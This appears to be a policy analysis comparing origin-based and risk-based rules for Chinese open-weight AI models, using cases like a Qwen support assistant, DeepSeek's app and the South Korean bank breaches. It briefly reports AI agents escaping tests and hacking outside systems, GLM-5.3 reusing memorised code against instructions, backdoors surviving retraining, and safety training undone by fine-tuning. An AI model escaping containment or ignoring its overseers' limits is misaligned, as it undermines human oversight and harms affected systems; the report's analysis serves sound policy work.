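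The two estimates of how far open models lag can both be right because they measure different things. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap in building exploits was about four months. Epoch combines results from several tests into one score, and a model can catch up on one skill sooner than on the rest. AISI found the same pattern in the older GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had been six to ten months behind.

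American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so neither figure measures the gap to the best American models. The best open model also changes quickly. In the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) test in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished all of it in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting any part of the attack.

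The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers had left a way in, so success there does not mean K3 could break into a well-run bank.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks and refused none when the security company Irregular tested it. This was Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

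Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores, which may partly reflect what a model has already read. In a separate test of finding flaws in public software, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the company examined. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code as well, so this is a problem for the tests in general.

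Price also affects who can use these abilities. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did not get as far as the other two. Cheap models let attackers make more attempts and defenders run more searches for flaws.

### Choices by Chinese developers

The Beijing company Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to be good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Closed-model developers can keep such a rule for as long as they like, while Zhipu lost control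 of its model once it published the weights.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Such filtering is harder for users to undo than a trained refusal, because they have to teach the model what it never learned. But the model's predecessor had scored only 33 per cent, so the general improvement in ability raised the score several times as much as the filtering lowered it.

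Both companies work under the same government, but one developed its model's hacking ability and the other tried to limit it. Models made outside China can also have this ability, because it comes from what a developer trains a model to do and from general progress in coding and planning.

GLM-5.3's skills are also useful for defence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Zhipu rated fewer than half of the vulnerabilities as medium or high severity. The company also offers a service that scans code for flaws. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate a real break-in is better evidence, because the victim chose the model after American ones had refused to help.

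### Real attacks and runaway agents

The House chairmen presented the South Korean bank breaches as an early warning about Chinese models. The attacker's tool did run on a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek's models were not the best available for hacking. In AISI's simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than an Anthropic model from seven months earlier that was not a leader in hacking even then. If V4-Pro or a weaker model was enough to help breach several banks, the attacker's skill and gaps in the banks' defences may explain much of the outcome.

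Attackers use closed American models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the group at first, but the company could see what the group was doing and ban its accounts. The developer can't monitor or ban an attacker who runs the model from downloaded weights. In the South Korean case, DeepSeek could have cut the attacker off only if the tool was using DeepSeek's online service.

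Some security failures happen without an attacker. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases of AI agents escaping from tests and hacking outside systems, including one involving Kimi K3. These incidents involved both closed American models and an open Chinese one, which points to capability and weak containment as causes. There are too few cases to compare rates between countries, and a company that looks harder for such incidents will report more.

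### Risks by cause

In the table, "measured" means someone tested models or recorded the events, and "inferred" means the conclusion rests on reasoning about how models or developers work.

| Risk | Main cause | What origin adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer receives users' data | Way of running: its app or API | Affects which government can demand the data | Inferred from how models run, and easy to check |
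| Refusal of political requests about China | Training, platform filters or both | Much higher refusal rates in Chinese models | Difference measured; effect of regulation inferred |
| Answers that adopt Beijing's account | Training and the language of the question | More such answers from Chinese models | Measured, with only two non-Chinese models in the image study |
| Deliberate backdoor | Influence over training | Possibly a motive | Possibility measured in experiments; presence in Chinese models inferred |
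| Worse code when a request mentions Tibet | Unknown | Probably a side effect of political training | Effect measured in one older model; cause inferred |
| Weak refusals in the published model | Developer's safety work | Unclear, since Chinese models differ widely | Measured, but mostly against protected American services |
| Hijacking of agents | Developer's safety work | Unclear, for the same reason | Measured |
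| Users removing refusals | Openness | Nothing | Inferred for each new model from access to its weights |
| Skilled hacking | Capability | Nothing necessary; American models lead | Measured |
| Misuse that no developer can cut off | Openness combined with capability | Nothing | Inferred |
| Agents escaping from tests | Capability and weak containment | Nothing apparent | Incidents recorded; cause inferred |

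## Rules by origin and rules by risk, applied to the same cases

Some dangers of Chinese open-weight models come from training in China, and others would be the same if the developer were American. To reduce these dangers, a government could base its rules on developers' nationality, models' abilities, how people use models, or the reliability of suppliers in general. Applying each kind of rule to the same cases makes the differences easiest to see.

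### What makes a set of rules coherent

Officials can call almost any restriction risk-based, so the term needs a stricter definition. Coherent rules treat similar risks the same way, impose measures in proportion to the harm, and rest on testable reasons.

Treating like risks alike means applying the same duties to two models if they help criminals equally and their developers can do equally little to control them. Two models with the same test scores can still pose different risks, and so warrant different treatment, if one developer has to obey secret orders from a hostile government and the other doesn't. But the rule should then be about secret orders, so that it also covers any other country whose government can give them.

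Whether a measure is proportionate depends on what it prevents, compared with what people could do anyway. Just Security points out that the marginal risk, meaning the risk a public model adds, varies with the user. A large state may already have powerful closed models, so another public model adds little to what it can do, but a small criminal group may depend on whatever it can download.

A reason for restricting a model is testable if the official who gives it can say what finding would end the restriction. "The model sends data to China" is testable, because an operator can disconnect a self-hosted copy and see whether it still works. No finding about the model could change the fact that it comes from an adversary, so a restriction based only on origin fails this test. Governments have to keep some evidence secret, but a judge or inspector with a security clearance could examine it.

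Coherent rules are not necessarily effective. A crude ban might happen to stop a real attack, which an even-handed rule can't do if nobody enforces it.

### The case for using origin anyway

Brookings writes that calls to restrict Chinese models usually cite security threats with "little to no supporting evidence". That criticism is fair for backdoors, since nobody has documented one in a Chinese model. But the best arguments for rules based on origin do not depend on finding one.

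One argument for rules by origin is that a Chinese developer would have little hope of fighting a secret order from an intelligence service in court. Every government can give orders to its companies, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic showed, but Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon in a separate dispute and won one of the two cases.

Testing cannot remove this worry, because nobody can read a developer's intentions from a model's weights, and a model with a backdoor can pass the leading safety benchmarks, as Fedasiuk notes. A buyer who cannot learn enough by examining the model has to consider who made it, as people do with medicines and locks.

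Dependence on Chinese developers is a separate risk that testing a model would not reveal. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If so, the low prices may not last. Beijing could also restrict exports by all Chinese developers at once, so keeping Kimi as a backup would do little to protect a company that uses Qwen.

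Finally, an origin rule is easy to apply. A purchasing officer in a small town can look up in a minute where a company has its headquarters, but cannot repeat a federal laboratory's tests.

How much these arguments justify depends on what the model does. If a company only has to weigh its own savings against sabotage, it should avoid the Chinese model when

*added yearly chance of sabotage × damage > yearly savings*

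Suppose the model saves $1 million a year. (All figures are invented.) If sabotage of an electricity grid's controls would cost $10 billion, avoiding the model is worthwhile once its origin adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of sabotage. If sabotage of a customer support assistant would cost $20 million, the added chance would have to exceed 1 in 20.

Nobody knows how much Chinese origin adds to the real probability, but an increase of 1 in 10,000 is much easier to believe than one of 1 in 20. Origin could therefore reasonably be decisive for the grid and matter little for the support assistant, even if both use the same model. The formula leaves out harm beyond the company, including national dependence, which a government might want to add.

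### Four rules

The rules below are simplified versions of ones that governments or researchers have discussed.

- **Origin ban.** Nobody in the United States may use or supply a model from a developer headquartered in China.
- **Capability threshold.** Nobody may publish or host a model that scores above a set level on hacking tests until a government laboratory has tested it and approved its safeguards. The developer's country makes no difference.
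- **Conditions on hosting and sensitive use.** Cloud companies that offer models must verify large customers, keep logs and cut off attackers. Government agencies, hospitals, power companies and similar operators must keep sensitive data on approved servers, block unnecessary connections, check code that models write, and have a replacement ready.
- **Supplier criteria.** The same sensitive operators must rate each supplier on whether a government could secretly compel it, whether it could alter or cut off the product after delivery, and how well it documents the product. They may not use badly rated suppliers for sensitive work. Like the EU's 5G toolbox, the criteria name no country.

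### Five cases

**A self-hosted Qwen support assistant.** A travel company runs an adapted Qwen model on American servers to answer guests' questions, much as Airbnb does. The origin ban would force it to switch models, which would reduce its dependence on Alibaba and remove any slant in answers about Taiwan, a subject guests rarely ask about. The ban would not protect guests' data from Alibaba, because Alibaba never receives any. Switching could be expensive. A study cited by the American Action Forum found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, though an American open-weight model might cost much less than a closed one.

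The capability threshold would not cover the assistant unless its version of Qwen was good at hacking. As models improve in general, more of them may cross a fixed threshold, and companies might eventually need approval even for models they use only to sort refunds. The conditions would affect the assistant only through the cloud company's duties, and the supplier criteria would not apply to a travel company.

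An origin ban works well against DeepSeek's own app, because the danger is that users' words go to China, and Apple and Google can remove the app from their American stores. A developer who connects a product to DeepSeek's API creates the same danger on a larger scale. Fedasiuk says a single request to the V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words. The capability threshold has no bearing on this danger. The conditions and the supplier criteria would keep the app out of agencies and hospitals but not off private phones. A general privacy law could cover private phones, and data protection authorities in Italy and Germany have tried to use privacy law this way.

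A rule can easily fail to distinguish this case from the Qwen assistant. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) grouped open-weight models with models accessed through an API, although the developer receives data only through the API.

**A Zhipu model in the hands of an attacker abroad.** The House chairmen mentioned only a DeepSeek model in connection with the South Korean bank breaches, but CrowdStrike found that the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Some of the work ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By mid-October the attacks had reached 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms,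 expose 100,000 records*).

An American origin ban would have restricted American defenders who use Zhipu's models, as Hugging Face did, without restricting the attacker. The capability threshold nominally covers GLM-5.3, but the US government cannot stop a Beijing company from publishing it. It could order American websites and cloud companies to drop the model, which would inconvenience an attacker until they found another copy. The threshold would have more effect on Grok, because its developer is American.

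Conditions on hosting could help if the attacker rented computers from an American company. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. The largest models are also hard to run privately. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. But an attacker could choose a smaller model or a cloud company outside the United States.

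The South Korean authorities could do more about the banks than about the models. By 8 October they had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed, and they planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable. Such rules help against any attacker, regardless of the model used.

**An American product built on Kimi.** Cursor's Composer 2 is a real example. An origin ban covers it only if derivatives of Chinese models count as Chinese. The capability threshold treats it like any other coding tool. The conditions would require a power company to check the code it writes, which also guards against insecure code from American models. The supplier criteria work only if buyers also assess the underlying model's developer, because Cursor's maker is an American company and could get a good rating while Moonshot, which develops Kimi, got a bad one.

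**An American open-weight model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3** was still hypothetical in October, when Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cybersecurity. An attack with either model would harm a bank equally, but the origin ban would not cover the American one, so the ban treats equal risks differently.

The capability threshold would cover this model, and the government could enforce it because the developer is within its jurisdiction. But the rule, though neutral on paper, would restrain American developers much more than Chinese ones, and it could push users in other countries toward Chinese models, as Just Security warned. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that they should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

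Requiring a delay instead of approval might be a reasonable compromise. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But a delay is useful only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. A sensible threshold for requiring a delay would therefore rise as the best freely available model improved, which would also exempt refund assistants.

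| Case | Origin ban | Capability threshold | Hosting and use conditions | Supplier criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted Qwen assistant | Catches, mostly needlessly | Leaves alone, unless the model is a strong hacker | Light duties, through the cloud company | Do not apply |
| DeepSeek's app | Catches | Misses | Catch in sensitive workplaces; miss private users | Catch in sensitive workplaces; miss private users |
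| Zhipu model, attacker abroad | Misses the attacker; catches American defenders needlessly | Covers the model, but Zhipu can ignore it | Catch only an attacker who rents from an American company | Miss |
| American product on Kimi weights | Catches if derivatives count | Catches if the product is a strong hacker | Catch in sensitive work | Catch only if buyers check components |
| Equally capable American open model | Misses | Catches | Catch in sensitive work and on American clouds | Probably accept it in the United States |
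| Who could enforce the rule | Commerce Department, app stores and large companies; hardly anyone for private copies | Federal testers, but fully only against American developers | Cloud companies and industry regulators | Purchasing officers and industry regulators |

For agencies, hospitals and power companies, the conditions and supplier criteria together would achieve most of what an origin ban would, without restricting the travel company. A ban would do more to reduce dependence across the whole economy, and it would protect ordinary companies from a backdoor, if there is one. Whether these benefits outweigh the harms depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Brookings expects other countries to retaliate against a ban, and compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left Americans with higher prices and less choice. The comparison is imperfect because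 American companies can download open-weight models for free, then alter and run them on their own, and cars have no equivalent.

Supplier criteria require judgments about foreign law and corporate control that a small water company cannot make, so it would probably just look up where each supplier is based. A central agency could make these judgments once, publish its reasons and let suppliers appeal their ratings. Using those ratings would be little more work for the water company than following an origin rule.

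Criteria that name no country can also count against American suppliers. A French hospital that asked whether a foreign government could cut off its model would have to give Anthropic a low rating after June 2026, and might prefer a downloaded Kimi model, which nobody could withdraw.

### Adapted models and honest labels

An origin ban has to define how much of a Chinese model makes a product Chinese, and each available definition has a serious flaw.

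If the ban extends to every derivative, it covers the 113,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen, most of whose makers presumably have no connection to the Chinese state. It also covers R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese political restrictions. If the ban covers only unaltered models, a company can avoid it by fine-tuning a model slightly and renaming it.

The obvious compromise is to exempt models that someone has changed substantially, which would require a measure of change. The amount of computing used is the easiest to check, but it is a poor measure of safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. They did this to a closed model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the problem is not limited to downloadable weights. The Sleeper Agents experiment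 showed that even extensive retraining can leave hidden behaviour in place. European guidelines give a company that alters a model new duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes thinks this rule misses the most dangerous changes.

Distillation makes the definition even harder to apply, because a purchasing officer could not tell from a list of files that an American company had trained its model on Qwen's outputs.

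An origin ban also gives companies a reason to hide what their products contain. Even without a ban, the public learned what was inside Composer 2 only because an outsider revealed it. Under a ban, a company that disclosed its use of Chinese weights would have to stop selling its product, while a competitor that hid them could continue. Officials would then know less about where Chinese weights were in use.

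This matters for safety as well as fairness. If a researcher found a trigger in Kimi K2.5, everyone running a product based on it would need to know quickly. A useful record would list the base model and its exact version, who altered it, where it runs and who supplies its updates. The same record would help if someone found a fault in an American model.

Fedasiuk suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could require AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data and who can access it. He would also let customers find out where a developer trained the base model. Keeping these facts separate would let a customer tell the Qwen assistant on an American server from DeepSeek's app. The website notices under discussion in Washington might show only "uses Chinese AI", which wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two.

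Companies may be more willing to keep honest records if only buyers and regulators can see them. But ordinary customers, some of whom may object to Chinese models for their own reasons, would not find out when a product uses one.

### How published proposals compare

Fedasiuk's proposal does more than the other published proposals to match remedies to causes. He treats supply-chain tampering, intelligence collection, help for criminals and economic displacement as separate problems, and says the first is "not about China, but about AI as a technology". He opposes a general ban on Chinese models and would instead bar federal contractors from using AI that processes data on servers located in or accessible from adversary countries. Under that rule, contractors could not use DeepSeek's app but could use a self-hosted Qwen assistant.

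Fedasiuk also wants websites such as Hugging Face to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of tampering. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This is a good reason to scan files, though suspicious files are not necessarily malicious. It is not evidence of behaviour hidden in the weights, which such a scan would not detect, although Fedasiuk tends to discuss the two problems together.

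His proposal for cloud companies is harder to defend. Models on American clouds would have to pass standard tests of how well they refuse dangerous requests, and he expects this to exclude many Chinese models "implicitly". A neutral test makes sense only if its supporters would accept the result when a Chinese model passes and an American one fails. The test might also force a travel company to stop using Qwen because the model will answer questions about explosives, even though the company's guests never ask such questions.

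The R Street Institute's *Open-Source AI in America* warns that Chinese open-source AI could erode American technological leadership if unchallenged, but the measures it recommends name no country. They are voluntary guidelines, joint work on testing methods, and protection from lawsuits that varies with a project's risk. These measures would suit the Qwen assistant and the product built on Kimi, especially if the legal protection depended on following the guidelines. But DeepSeek and a foreign attacker could ignore voluntary guidelines.

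The American Action Forum asks policymakers to weigh evidence of added risk against the benefits of open models. Its example is AT&T, which uses open models, some of them Chinese, for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80 per cent. This is a sound approach, but the Forum doesn't say what evidence would justify a restriction, so an official could not use it to decide any of the five cases.

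Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can undermine safety if people have no supervised alternative, because they will move to unsupervised ones. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey suggests that some employees ignore bans, but not that bans reduce safety overall, since usage might have been higher without them. His argument applies most to the origin ban if companies respond by hiding which models they use, and least if they switch to an American model on a monitored cloud.

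Gomes himself proposes building controls into the chips that run AI. A chip could, for example, keep a verifiable record of large training runs or limit the computing power available to unverified work. Of all these proposals, only this one might restrain an attacker abroad who runs a downloaded model on private hardware. But it would require new chips almost everywhere, China's participation, and an international supervisory body, which Gomes compares to the one for nuclear energy. Gomes acknowledges the problems of older hardware and civil liberties, so this is at best a long-term project.

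Woodward and Rogoyski look at the same rules from the position of America's allies. They recommend open-weight models as a reserve against another cut-off like the one in June. But if the US government also decides which foreign open-weight models American companies may offer, both the main supply and the reserve depend on American decisions. A British user could lose access to Kimi because of an order to Hugging Face that was not meant to apply to Britain.

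The Little Tech Association's July letter draws a helpful distinction. It accepts stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in an adversary country develops, controls or operates remotely. It says that hosting or fine-tuning public weights at home should not trigger those rules unless foreign control, remote access or exposure of data continues. This distinction clearly separates DeepSeek's app from the Qwen assistant. But a backdoor would not need a continuing connection to its maker, so a power company would still need to check what the model does.

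Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that restrict models to publish their criteria, consult allies in advance and exempt allies where possible. Publishing the criteria would let others test the reasons for a restriction. An exemption for allies would also be a rule based on nationality, applied to users instead of developers, and would need the same kind of justification.

They also advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, and enough computing power to run them, rather than rely on such promises. The United States similarly tells its own national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their systems. A British hospital that followed this advice could keep running Kimi after Hugging Face removed it, but one that reached the model through an American cloud company could not.
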